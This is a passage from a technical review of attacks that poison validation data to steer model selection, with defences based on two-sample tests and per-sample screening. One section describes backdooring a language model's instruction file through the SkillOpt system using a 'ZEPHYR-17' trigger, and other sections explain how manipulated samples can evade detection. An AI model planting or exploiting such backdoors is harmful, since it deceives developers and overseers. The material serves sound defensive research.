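αᵢ = (highest metric − metric of candidate i) / (highest metric − lowest metric)

Suppose the attacker wants a slow model, and three candidates take 2, 3 and 6 milliseconds per input. Their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, and their losses on the generated samples are 5, 4 and 1, so H is (5 + 3 + 0)/3, or about 2.7. Samples that the fast models get badly wrong raise H and leave the slow model with the lowest loss.

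This objective doesn't quite match the attacker's aim, because it rewards samples on which the other models do badly, whether or not the preferred model does well. The preferred model has a weight of zero, so its loss doesn't affect H. If the slow model's loss in the example rose from 1 to 9, H would stay the same, but the victim would reject the slow model because it would now have the highest loss.

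The square causes another problem. Petrucci and colleagues describe training as pushing H up, but the objective is lowest when H equals R + K. If R + K is 4, raising H from 2.7 to 4 lowers the objective to zero, and raising H further to 6 increases the objective to 4. When H exceeds R + K, training pushes H down or makes the reconstructions worse. In the one training run they plot, R and H follow the same trend. They conclude that making samples effective conflicts with making them realistic, which may be true, but the square would tie R and H together anyway. The generated samples look almost nothing like the originals, which gives defenders a way to spot them.

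### How often the attack worked

The experiments cover three classification tasks. For MNIST, the 180 candidates were plain feedforward networks. For CIFAR-10, the victim chose among 42 DenseNets, image networks with many connections between layers, which differed in the number of blocks, the width of one layer and the learning rate. Speech Commands is a collection of one-second recordings of 35 spoken commands, and its 16 candidates were convolutional networks with two to eight convolutional layers. Petrucci and colleagues trained every grid twice, once for the victim and once to supply the black-box attacker with substitutes. (That makes 476 models, although they give the total as 472.)

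They also attacked parts of each grid, such as the 30 MNIST networks that share a learning rate. This gave 25 sets of candidates for MNIST, nine for CIFAR-10 and seven for Speech Commands, each containing between four and 180 models. An attack counts as a success if the victim ends up with a model that scores higher on the hijack metric, by any amount, than the model that genuine validation data would select.

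The counts below are the published success rates multiplied by the number of sets. They combine white-box and black-box attacks, all of which replaced the whole validation set.

| Hijack metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on genuine validation data | 50 of 50 | 17 of 18 | 14 of 14 |
| Processing time | 46 of 50 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 14 |
| Simulated energy use | 46 of 50 | 10 of 18 | not measured |
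| Non-zero activations | 48 of 50 | 12 of 18 | 2 of 14 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks. By definition, the honest choice has the lowest loss on genuine validation data, so any other choice counts as a successful attack. Picking a model at random would count as a success 179 times out of 180 in the largest grid and three times out of four in the smallest.

For the other metrics, a random pick's chance of success is the share of candidates that score higher than the honest choice. If the honest choice were of middling speed, a random pick would succeed about half the time, which is close to the reported 9 of 18 and 6 of 14. The attack's results on MNIST look much better, but a random pick could also do well there if the honest choice happened to be a small, fast network. Petrucci and colleagues report no comparison with random picks or with plain noise as validation data, so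 their results don't show how much the trained generator contributed.

Knowing the candidate models' weights made almost no difference. White-box attacks succeeded 131 times out of 157 and black-box attacks 129 times. Petrucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the samples transfer well from substitute models to the real ones. The success rates would also be similar if the samples exploited nothing specific to the models.

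### How much damage it did

The next table shows the size of the effect for the full grids, again with the whole validation set replaced. Each entry is the value for the attacked choice divided by the value for the honest choice, first for the white-box attacker and then for the black-box one. A value below 1 means the attack backfired.

| Hijack metric | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
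| Loss on genuine validation data | 21.27 / 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Processing time | 3.82 / 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Simulated energy use | 1.24 / 1.24 | 1.01 / 1.01 | not measured |
| Non-zero activations | 6.29 / 6.29 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

An attack meant to select a slow speech model selected one that was 20% faster than the model that would have been chosen without the attack. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack selected a model that was 23% faster. The black-box attack on CIFAR-10 counts as a success, but its unrounded ratio is 1.001, and a slowdown of 0.1% could easily be a measurement error.

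The MNIST column has the same values for both kinds of attacker because every attack ended with the same model, whichever metric the attacker was trying to raise. That model was slow, with many active neurons and 21.27 times the loss of the honest choice. It may have learned nothing. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 on any sample. If the model had that loss, the honest choice had a loss of 0.11, which is ordinary for a small network on MNIST. Deep plain networks often fail to train at an unsuitable learning rate, and the grid contains networks of up to ten layers with rates from 0.0001 to 0.05.

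If that guess is right, the most dramatic result has a simple explanation. On meaningless images with arbitrary labels, a model that has learned nothing still has a loss of 2.30, while confident models are often wrong and so have a much higher loss. Images of pure noise might then have worked just as well. Petrucci and colleagues don't publish the losses, so this remains a guess, but anyone with the code could check it.

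The MNIST result also bears on how easily a victim would notice the attack. In *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, a shorter version of the work, presented at a neural-network conference in April 2026, Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues write that the attack hardly affects classification performance unless the attacker is trying to raise the loss. That conflicts with the preprint, which reports the same MNIST model for all metrics. The attacker who wanted a slow network got one with 21 times the loss, which the victim would notice at once on a clean test set.

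Because the worst candidate in the grid limits the damage, Petrucci and colleagues also use a normalised score:

score = (metric of attacked choice − metric of honest choice) / (highest metric in the grid − metric of honest choice)

The score is 1 if the victim selects the candidate with the highest metric, 0 if the attack changes nothing, and negative if the attack backfires. The paper reports that larger and more varied grids make the attack more harmful. A team whose candidates are all decent would probably see something closer to the CIFAR-10 result, where the loss rose by 12% to 18%.

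### What the headline percentages mean

The abstract of the preprint by Petrucci and colleagues reports an average success rate of 75.42%, a generalisation loss of 88.30%, added latency of 83.33% and added energy use of up to 105.85%. All four figures can be reproduced from the published tables, though none means exactly what a reader would assume.

The success rate is the plain average of 66 table entries, some of which describe 18 attacks and some only one. Counting each attack once gives 260 successes out of 314, or 83%. By that count the rate was 95% on MNIST, 67% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on Speech Commands.

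The 88.30% is how much lower the honest choice's loss would be than that of an attacked model with the average loss ratio. The six loss ratios in the table above average 8.549, and 1 − 1/8.549 is 0.8830. The figure is not a normalised score or a loss of accuracy. MNIST dominates the average. Without it, the same formula gives 54%, and for the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 alone it gives 11%. The preprint reports no accuracies for the attacked models, so how many more inputs they would misclassify is not known.

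The latency figure comes from a different formula, the average ratio minus one, which would put the increase in loss at 755%. The latency figure also depends entirely on MNIST. On the other two datasets the average ratio is 0.84, so the attack reduced latency by 16% on average.

For energy, Petrucci and colleagues averaged the simulated energy ratios together with the activation ratios. Simulated energy use alone rose by 12.65% on average and never by more than about 24%, while the activation count rose by 168% on average. The activation count tracks energy use, but the two can increase by very different amounts. In the first MNIST column, activations increased by a factor of 6.29 and energy use by a factor of 1.24.

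Some statements in the text don't match the tables either. According to the text, the attack succeeded every time in 22 of 33 white-box entries and 23 of 33 black-box ones, but the tables show 20 and 18. The attack on generalisation also worked in every case, according to the text, but one of the six black-box attacks on the smallest CIFAR-10 sets failed. These slips don't change the overall result. The conference version leaves out the headline percentages and the success-rate tables but keeps the ratios.

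In the abstract of the conference version, Pajola and colleagues write that the attack needs no access to the training data, the models' internals or the system's configuration. But even the preprint's black-box attacker knows the training data and the candidate architectures, and no experiment in either version tests an attacker who knows neither.

### How small a fraction suffices

Petrucci and colleagues also mixed generated samples with genuine ones, with the generated samples making up 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the set. They chart the average normalised score only for the smaller sets of candidates. On the two image datasets, replacing every sample had no clear advantage over replacing fewer, and they conclude that manipulating a smaller portion of the validation set can be enough. On Speech Commands, the scores were erratic. The average for the activation metric was far below zero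 because some attacks backfired badly.

This evidence goes no lower than 10%, so it doesn't show that an attacker with 1% of the samples would succeed. By the condition for reversing a choice, the manipulated samples must separate the two models by 9 times their gap in clean loss at 10%, and by 99 times at 1%. In the MNIST guess above, the honest choice has a loss of 0.11 and the useless model 2.30, so the required separation is about 20 at 10% and about 217 at 1%. A separation of 217 is hardly realistic. An attacker with 1% would have to settle for a candidate whose clean loss is close to that of the honest choice, which would do less damage.

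The experiments also do not cover early stopping, learning-rate cuts or the choice between checkpoints of a single run. Pajola and colleagues list cross-validation as future work.

### Poisoned validation answers for a language model's instructions

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, attacked SkillOpt, one of the systems that improve a language model by editing its written instructions and leaving its weights unchanged. SkillOpt runs the model on a batch of tasks and scores the results against reference answers. A component called the Analyst, itself a language model, studies the failures and proposes edits to a text file called a Skill, which the model being improved reads before every task. SkillOpt then performs model selection on these text files, scoring the edited Skill on a validation set and adopting it only if it beats the current one.

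The main task was to answer trivia questions using search results. The attacker added the tag "ZEPHYR-17" to some questions and replaced their correct answers with "ZEPHYR VERIFIED". The aim was to produce a backdoored Skill that makes the model give this phrase whenever the tag appears and behave normally otherwise.

In four runs with 100 training questions, ten of them poisoned, Koh and colleagues varied only the number of poisoned validation questions. When none of the 100 validation questions were poisoned, the Analyst wrote the attacker's rule several times, but no Skill containing it was ever selected. When 5, 10 or 20 were poisoned, a Skill containing the rule was selected, and the rule was still there at the end of the run. The Analyst never sees the validation answers, so the poisoned questions could only have affected the result by changing the scores that decided which Skill to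 keep.

In the run with ten poisoned validation questions, the winning Skill scored 0.77 against 0.70 for the current one. It was marked correct on all ten poisoned questions and 67 of the 90 genuine ones. If the current Skill got none of the poisoned questions right, it must have answered 70 genuine ones correctly, three more than its replacement. SkillOpt would then have rejected the edit if it had used only the genuine questions.

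This seems to be the lowest manipulated fraction at which anyone has shown poisoned validation data supporting an attacker's choice. But the experiment had only one run at each level, and the scores vary by chance, so the results don't establish a success rate or a minimum fraction. The attacker also needed the poisoned training questions, because without them the Analyst has no reason to write the rule. The experiment is a small test of poisoning the training and validation sets together, a question left open by the language-model poisoning studies discussed earlier.

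Clean validation data did not always stop the backdoor. When 30% of the 400 training questions and none of the validation questions were poisoned, the backdoor got into the final Skill in all three runs. Each final Skill produced the attacker's phrase on all 200 tagged test questions and on none of the 200 untagged ones. Koh and colleagues attribute this to what they call a carrier effect. SkillOpt accepts or rejects a batch of edits as a whole, so a backdoor that leaves the validation score unchanged can get in alongside a useful edit.

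They tested this explanation on 40 validation questions. Adding a cleaned-up version of the backdoor left the average score at 0.17, and the edited Skill passed the validation check in three of ten attempts. The original Skill passed just as often, through chance variation alone. A useful edit raised the average to 0.37, with or without the backdoor, and the Skill passed every time.

The attack was much less successful on a harder task, in which the model had to edit spreadsheets and the attacker wanted it to write an extra phrase into a particular cell whenever a tag appeared. No final Skill contained the exact rule in any of three runs, even with 20 of 80 training tasks and 10 of 40 validation tasks poisoned. The Analyst left out the phrase and the cell because its instructions were to avoid task-specific values. This left no suitable candidate for the poisoned validation tasks to favour.

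When Koh and colleagues changed that instruction, the Analyst did write the rule, but in two of the three runs SkillOpt dropped it because of a limit on the number of edits. When they inserted the rule by hand in one of those two runs, the Skill scored 0.70 against 0.45, a margin of ten tasks out of 40, and solved all ten poisoned tasks. SkillOpt would therefore have accepted the rule on the poisoned validation data if it hadn't already dropped it.

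### Changing what a network's units appear to mean

Developers also use validation data to interpret a finished model. Some tools describe what each unit (one channel of a convolutional layer) in an image network responds to. For example, MILAN runs the validation images through the network, finds the images and regions that activate a unit most strongly, and generates a short description of what they have in common, such as "Buses".

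*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) showed that an attacker who can alter the images can change the descriptions of a network's units. The attacker chooses a unit and a false description, then adjusts the pixels of selected images so that the unit responds less to its real subject and more to the false one. The attacker computes these adjustments with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the most effective direction and trims any pixel change that exceeds a fixed limit. This requires access to the network as well as the images.

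In their main example, they altered 800 of the 36,500 validation images of Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. This changed the description of one unit from "Buses" to "Beds", although no pixel value changed by more than 3/255 of its range, too little for a person to see. When they varied the number of altered images, the network's accuracy on the validation set never fell by more than 2%.

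They take this as evidence that accuracy would be a poor warning sign, and they are right, but the drop was small partly because so few images had changed. In the main example, only 2.2% of the images had changed, so accuracy could not have fallen by more than 2.2 percentage points even if the network had misclassified them all. The measurement also covers just one unit.

An attacker can also change the descriptions of more units. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on a second network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, by comparing descriptions before and after the attack with a text-similarity score, where 1 means identical. After judging a sample of pairs by hand, they treated a score of 0.642 or less as a change of meaning. The average score in the two deepest groups of layers was between 0.41 and 0.50. Their best-known result, that an attacker can change the descriptions of more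 than 80% of units with less than 10% of the images, is for a different tool, Network Dissection. In those experiments, the tool used a separate collection of annotated images called Broden, so the result doesn't directly show what an attack on a validation set can achieve.

MILAN's descriptions changed even without a deliberate attack. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changed 42% of the descriptions in the deepest convolutional layer tested when it was added to every image, and 16% when it was added to a fifth of the images.

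None of this changes the weights, the stopping point or the selected model. It changes only people's understanding of the model, which can still do harm. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an auditor who looks for units that respond to particular skin colours and has to rely on images from the developer. A developer with a biased model could supply altered images that hide those units.

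### Attacks on neighbouring kinds of data

Hyperparameter search looks like an obvious target for validation poisoning, but the closest studies poison the training set. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), the attacker leaves the defender's validation set clean and adds training samples that raise the model's loss on it. The defender uses that set to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, so the added samples influence both the weights and the hyperparameter. No published experiment seems to have poisoned validation data in automated machine learning, where software makes hundreds of such choices without anyone checking them.

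The same is true of data selection for language models, in which developers score a large pool of text and keep the best for training. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), the attacker adds harmful samples to the pool and has to make them score well enough to be kept. Altering the data used to judge quality would be a different attack, which could presumably influence many selections at once.

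In other studies, attackers corrupt the feedback that guides a choice. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) studies systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's prompt in response to scores or comments. Fake feedback raised the attack success rate by up to 0.48, while manipulated queries had little or no effect. As in the SkillOpt case, the false signal influences which prompt wins, but here it also reaches the system that writes the prompts.

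People may also use public rankings to choose a model. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated adding 20,000 rigged votes, which moved the chosen models up six places on average. Rigging only the comparisons that included the chosen model raised it about four places, and rigging other comparisons as well raised it about ten. The votes don't affect training, but a company that picks a model by its rank is selecting it using data that strangers can alter.

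*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes an attacker who controls only a benchmark's test set, both the inputs and the reference answers. The attacker's backdoor takes effect once a developer trains on that data or on examples generated from it. The attack is then training-set poisoning, even though the attacker changed only evaluation data.

Attackers can benefit from validation data without altering it. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) extends the regularisation study and assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker can read the trusted validation set. Under this assumption, a larger validation set helped both the attacker and the defender. Poisoned training samples designed against a model without regularisation became more effective with more validation data, because they no longer overfitted to a few validation points.

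## Testing whether a validation set still matches genuine data

One obvious defence is to test whether the validation set differs from data known to be genuine by more than chance would explain. This works well if an attacker has replaced most of the set. If the attacker controls only 1% of it, the poisoned set differs from genuine data only a hundredth as much as the manipulated samples do, and a general test on a set of ordinary size will usually miss the difference. No published study seems to have run such a test on a poisoned validation set, so the experiments in this section come from attacks on finished models and on training data.

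### How manipulated samples can differ

Manipulated samples can differ from genuine ones in their inputs, their labels, the relation between the two, or how their loss changes across models or epochs. The table gives examples, mostly from the attacks discussed earlier.

| Manipulation | Inputs | Share of each label | Relation of input to label | Loss over the epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from a generator like MOSHI's | Differ clearly | Can match | Differs | Depends on the attacker's aim |
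| All ten wolves relabelled as dogs | Match | Differs, as no wolves are left | Differs | Rises as the model learns to recognise wolves |
| Five wolves and five dogs with swapped labels | Match | Matches | Differs | Rises as the model learns to tell them apart |
| Copies of mislabelled training samples | Nearly match | Nearly matches | Differs | Stays high, then falls |
| Real, correctly labelled photographs that later checkpoints get wrong | Differ in ways that are hard to name | Can match | Nearly matches | Rises |

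*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) analyses the kind of change in the third row, but applies it to the training data of image generators. Suppose a validation set has 100 photographs of wolves and 100 of dogs, all correctly labelled, and an attacker swaps the labels of five of each. Now 95 wolves have the label "wolf", five wolves have the label "dog", and five dogs have the label "wolf". The set still has 100 photographs of wolves and 100 "wolf" labels, so checking the images alone or the labels alone does not reveal the swap. In general, the attacker moves the same share of samples out of two diagonal cells of a two-by-two table and into the other two, which leaves every row and column total unchanged.

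Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by how much a very simple detector would have to know about the clean data. Level 0 attacks change the number of samples, level 1 attacks change the distribution of a single feature, and level 2 attacks change only how two features occur together. They consider a level 2 check infeasible because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For pairs, though, the growth is only quadratic. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and so 306,936 pairs of pixels, which a computer can handle easily. If the defender only wants to know how each pixel relates to the label, there are just 784 pairs to check. (Single pixels are poor features, but the same count applies to better ones.)

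The loss is not really separate from the other three, because a model's loss on a sample depends only on the input and the label. If manipulated samples had the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as genuine ones, every model would have the same expected loss on both, and the manipulated samples would not bias the choice of model or epoch. A successful attack therefore has to use samples that differ statistically from genuine ones, unless the attacker relies on luck.

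An attacker who controls the split can bias the choice of model without altering any samples, by drawing many random validation sets and keeping the most favourable one. Suppose the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 0.3 across genuine samples. Out of 100 random sets of 1,000 samples, the most favourable to the worse model would shift the average difference by about 0.024 in its favour, enough to overturn a true lead of 0.02. No test could show that the samples are fake, because they are all genuine.

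### Two-sample tests from the ground up

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Here, the two sets are the validation set and a trusted reference set, which is a small, access-restricted set of samples whose origin and labels the defender has checked.

The defender first needs a number that measures how much the two sets differ, such as the difference in average brightness. Even two genuine sets will differ a little, so the next step is to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. A permutation test does this as follows:

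1. Compute the difference between the two sets.
2. Pool all the samples, shuffle them and divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the difference between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 10,000.
5. Count how often a shuffled division gives a difference at least as large as the original one. That share is the p-value.

If both sets are genuine, the original division is like any other random division, so it will rarely stand out. Defenders usually raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. A genuine set then causes a false alarm 5% of the time, so a team that tests a new genuine set every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

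Average brightness is a crude measure, since two very different sets of images can be equally bright. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) considers a large family of functions of the input and takes the one whose average differs most between the two sets. With a suitable family, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one, because the result depends only on how similar the samples are to each other:

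MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The function that measures similarity is called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−distance²/2h²), which is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth h determines what counts as distant.

For the sets A = {0, 1} and B = {3, 4} with h = 1, the similarity within each set is 0.61 and the average similarity between them is 0.04, so MMD² is about 1.13. The only two other ways to divide the four numbers into pairs give −0.65 and −0.48. (The estimate can be negative because it leaves out the similarity of each sample to itself.) The original division has the highest value, but with only three possible divisions the p-value cannot be below one third. With four samples in each set, there would be 35 divisions and the p-value could be as low as 0.03.

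The energy distance works in the same way but uses distances instead of similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between A and B − average distance within A − average distance within B

For the same two sets it is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. The MMD formula gives the same number if the similarity is the negative of the distance. The advantage is that the defender doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

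### What the tests have caught and missed

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used MMD to look for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. They tested it on MNIST handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions.

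A batch of 50 examples was enough to detect most of the attacks, and 10 were enough for the most visible one. One attack on an MNIST network needed 100. Another, on decision trees, changed only about one pixel per digit and went undetected even with 500 examples. Testing each class separately often reduced the number needed, and 50 or fewer examples per class were then enough in most cases. All of these batches contained only attacked inputs, so the results correspond to a validation set in which the attacker controls every sample.

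The test also reacts to harmless changes. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits, and 0.603 for the attack that raised it most. Digits that were only blurred scored 1.021, higher than any attack. A new camera or different image cropping could therefore trigger the test, and the defender would still have to find out why.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that the same test misses a stronger attack, even when the attacker does not try to evade it. The test did not flag a set of 100 attacked images, and on CIFAR-10 it did not flag even 10,000. They also found that another detector had worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of real digits are almost always exactly zero, while those of attacked digits are not. That difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, so a detector's success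 on altered digits is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the Gaussian kernel, and the test failed again. They blamed the way researchers had used it. For example, the kernel compared raw pixels, although two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, and nobody had tuned its bandwidth. They replaced the pixels with the outputs of the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, tuned the kernel on part of the data and ran the test on the rest. In batches of 500, this version detected six kinds of attack more often than the older tests did, although no pixel had changed by more than about 3% of its range. It also worked when the layer outputs came from a different network than the one under attack.

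This is encouraging for validation data, because a team choosing between trained models already has networks that can supply such features. But more sensitive features are not always better. Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of features that other researchers had designed to spot adversarial examples, and both had false alarm rates far above 5% on natural images.

They found a third problem in the shuffling. A permutation test assumes that the samples are independent, which is false if an attacker has made four altered versions of each image. The test then reports a difference more than 5% of the time when both sets come from the same source. Their solution, the wild bootstrap, leaves the samples in place and multiplies their contributions by random numbers that are correlated from one sample to the next, which preserves the dependence. Genuine validation sets can have the same problem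 if they contain several frames of one video or several scans of one patient.

### Why one percent is hard to see

Gao and colleagues also tested batches that mixed natural and attacked images, and their version again did much better than the others. But simple algebra shows that any such test is limited when the manipulated fraction ε is small.

Take any function of the samples, such as brightness. Its average over the poisoned set differs from its average over genuine data by ε times the difference between manipulated and genuine samples. This is true of every function, including the one with the largest difference, so

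MMD(genuine, poisoned set) = ε × MMD(genuine, manipulated)

The usual estimate is of MMD², which is multiplied by ε² when only a fraction ε of the samples is manipulated. At 1%, it falls to a ten-thousandth of its full value. With n samples in each set, the chance variation in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². If 50 samples are enough when all of them are manipulated, a set with 10% manipulated samples needs about 5,000, and a set with 1% needs about 500,000, with a reference set of the same size. These figures are a rough extrapolation from the results of Grosse and colleagues. In their survey of training-set poisoning, Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the data as a small amount, and even 10% would be hard to notice in a validation set of 1,000.

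A test of a single feature can do better if the defender happens to pick the right one. Suppose the defender knows the feature's mean in genuine data, and the manipulated samples lie d standard deviations away from it. They shift the mean of the whole set by εd standard deviations, while the chance error of that mean is 1/√n. The ratio of the two is

z = εd√n

For a genuine set, the test statistic exceeds 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, so defenders often use 1.96 as the threshold. The table shows how many standard deviations out the manipulated samples must lie to reach it. The first row uses the size of the Spambase validation set described earlier.

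| Validation samples | 1% manipulated | 5% manipulated | 10% manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With 1,000 samples and 1% manipulated, the test catches only samples so extreme that checking each sample individually would probably find them anyway. With 50,000 samples and the same percentage manipulated, it can detect 500 manipulated samples that are each less than one standard deviation from the mean, none of which would look odd alone. Testing the whole set is therefore most useful for large validation sets.

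The table makes detection look easier than it is. If z is 1.96 on average, random variation will put it below the threshold half the time. To catch 80% of attacks, the average has to be about 2.8, which means the samples must be 8.9 standard deviations out instead of 6.2. The defender also rarely knows which feature to test. Testing 100 features at the usual threshold causes about five false alarms on a genuine set, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.5. The samples would then have to be 11 standard deviations out for the test to catch them even half the time.

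The size of the reference set matters too. If the defender estimates the genuine mean from m trusted samples, the formula becomes

z = εd / √(1/n + 1/m)

With 50,000 validation samples but only 500 trusted ones, the manipulated samples have to be 8.8 standard deviations from the mean to be detected, instead of 0.88. Collecting more validation data would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small trusted set.

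### Testing class by class, and testing the loss

Comparing the inputs separately for each label makes the test more sensitive to attacks that concentrate on one class. Suppose 1,000 samples are divided equally among ten classes and all ten manipulated samples are in one class. They make up 10% of that class, and the distance needed for detection falls from 6.2 to about 2.0, or 2.8 if the defender raises the threshold to allow for ten tests. If the attacker instead puts one manipulated sample in each class, the distance needed is at least 19.6, much worse than when testing the whole set at once.

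A class-by-class test can also detect changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In the swap of wolves and dogs, the full set of images is unchanged, but the images labelled "wolf" now include five dogs. Those five are 5% of their class, so a feature on which dogs and wolves differ by 3.9 standard deviations would reach the threshold. A classifier's score for "wolf" might well differ by that much between the two animals.

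The best feature to test may be the change in loss itself, because the attacker cannot avoid altering it. To create a false plateau, the manipulated samples must turn a genuine fall in loss, Δ, into an observed change of zero or more. The average change in the poisoned set therefore differs from the genuine one by at least Δ, however few samples the attacker controls. If σ is the standard deviation of the change in loss across genuine samples, then

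z = Δ√n / σ

and the manipulated fraction has dropped out. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 samples hid a fall of 0.025 over five epochs. If σ is 0.3, which is only a guess, z is 2.6 and the attack is detectable.

However, the defender has to know the genuine change. Estimating it well enough to reach the threshold would take about 1,240 trusted samples, and a defender with that many could use them directly to decide when to stop. A smaller reference set can still detect larger attacks. For a hidden fall of 0.05, about 160 trusted samples would be enough under the same assumptions.

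### What it costs to look genuine

Making manipulated samples more realistic usually makes them less harmful. MOSHI's samples are at the unrealistic extreme and look almost nothing like the originals. Petrucci and colleagues suggest that a detector such as MagNet, designed to catch altered inputs to a finished model, might stop the attack. They did not test any detector, and they expect that future attacks may produce more realistic samples.

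Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, let the attacker choose the balance. Their attack poisons training data, not validation data, and it uses three neural networks. The generator makes poisoned samples, the discriminator learns to tell them from genuine ones, and the classifier stands in for the victim's model. The generator tries to increase a weighted sum:

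α × (the discriminator's loss) + (1 − α) × (the classifier's loss)

The generator is trained only to imitate genuine data when α is 1, and only to do damage when α is 0. In a small experiment with two overlapping clouds of points, the poisoned points matched one of the clouds at α = 1, moved towards the overlap as α decreased, and ended up far from any genuine data at α = 0.

The main experiments used the MNIST digits 3 and 5. With α = 0.1 and 40% of the training set poisoned, the classifier's error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. Higher values of α made the poisoned samples more realistic but did less harm. To test whether a defender could detect the attack, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained outlier detectors on 500 trusted samples per class and set them to reject 5% or 10% of genuine samples. For every α they tested from 0.1 up, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the poisoned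 samples than of the genuine ones, so the attacker needed very little realism to get past these detectors.

They attribute this to the generator's tendency to avoid unusual samples. Samples that are too typical also differ statistically from genuine data, so a two-sample test could detect them if the whole set came from the generator. If only 1% of the set is manipulated, the test has no realistic chance. Even if the detectors rejected none of the manipulated samples, the overall rejection rate would fall only from 5% to 4.95%.

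Making manipulated samples realistic should also weaken an attack on a validation set, although nobody has measured by how much. Many of the generated digits look like a mixture of a 3 and a 5, and models are seldom very confident about such images. Suppose the better of two models gives the label of an ambiguous digit a probability of 0.3 and the worse one gives it 0.7. Their losses on that digit differ by 0.85, so ten such digits in 1,000 samples can overturn a lead of only 0.009 in average loss. For a clearly false label, the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.5, and ten samples could then overturn a lead of 0.04.

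An attacker who changes only the labels of real images faces this trade-off only in how plausible the labels are, since the images themselves are realistic. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried a cautious version of label flipping, changing the labels only of images that already resembled the other class. It did less damage to the trained model than their generated samples did.

There is also some evidence of a trade-off between fooling a finished model and evading detection. Gao and colleagues made adversarial examples designed to evade their own test. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the classifier 100% of the time, those optimised only to evade the test fooled it 89% of the time, and those optimised for both aims fooled it 61% of the time. The test still detected all three kinds. Oddly, examples optimised for both aims fooled the classifier less often than those optimised only for evasion,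 and the paper doesn't explain why. The attacks targeted a simplified test with a fixed kernel, because the full version tunes its kernel anew on each batch. An attacker who could predict the tuning might do better.

### Alterations that share a pattern

Some poisoned training images contain changes that are invisible to people but have a very simple structure, such as the slightly altered CIFAR-10 images in the study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) calls such poisons availability attacks.

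*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), first released as *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*, examined the perturbations that four such attacks add to images. The perturbations are almost linearly separable, so a flat boundary can nearly sort them by the class of the image they belong to. Simple synthetic perturbations with the same property did as much damage as the advanced attacks. The network probably learns the added pattern as a shortcut and relies less on the object in the picture, so it fails on ordinary images, which lack the pattern. *Beyond Full Poisoning* lists linearly separable perturbations as a separate attack.

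The defender can't easily use this boundary as a test, because it separates the perturbations of one class from those of another, not altered images from genuine ones. Isolating a perturbation requires subtracting the original image, and a defender who has the originals can just compare the files.

These results concern training-set poisoning and probably don't carry over to an attacker who can alter only validation images, because no candidate model has learned to use the pattern as a shortcut if it is absent from the training set. The exception is a validation set that developers split from the same poisoned collection as the training set. A two-sample test that compares the two sets then finds no difference, because both contain the pattern. To detect it, the defender needs a reference set from a different source.

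## Finding the individual manipulated samples

A test on the whole validation set usually misses an attacker who controls 1% of it, but a defender can also score each sample separately and inspect the ones that stand out. One detector that does this found 96% of poisoned training images on average. Nobody seems to have tried it on a poisoned validation set, where some of the clues it uses would be missing. When manipulated samples are rare, most samples a detector flags are genuine, so a person has to check them before removing any.

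The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every validation sample a score that should be higher for manipulated samples than for genuine ones.
2. Sort the samples by score and take as many from the top as the reviewers have time for.
3. Inspect each one, comparing the input with its label and with any record of where it came from.
4. Keep a sample that is odd but genuine and correctly labelled. Relabel it if the input is genuine and the right label is clear. Remove it if someone has altered or generated the input, or if no single label fits.

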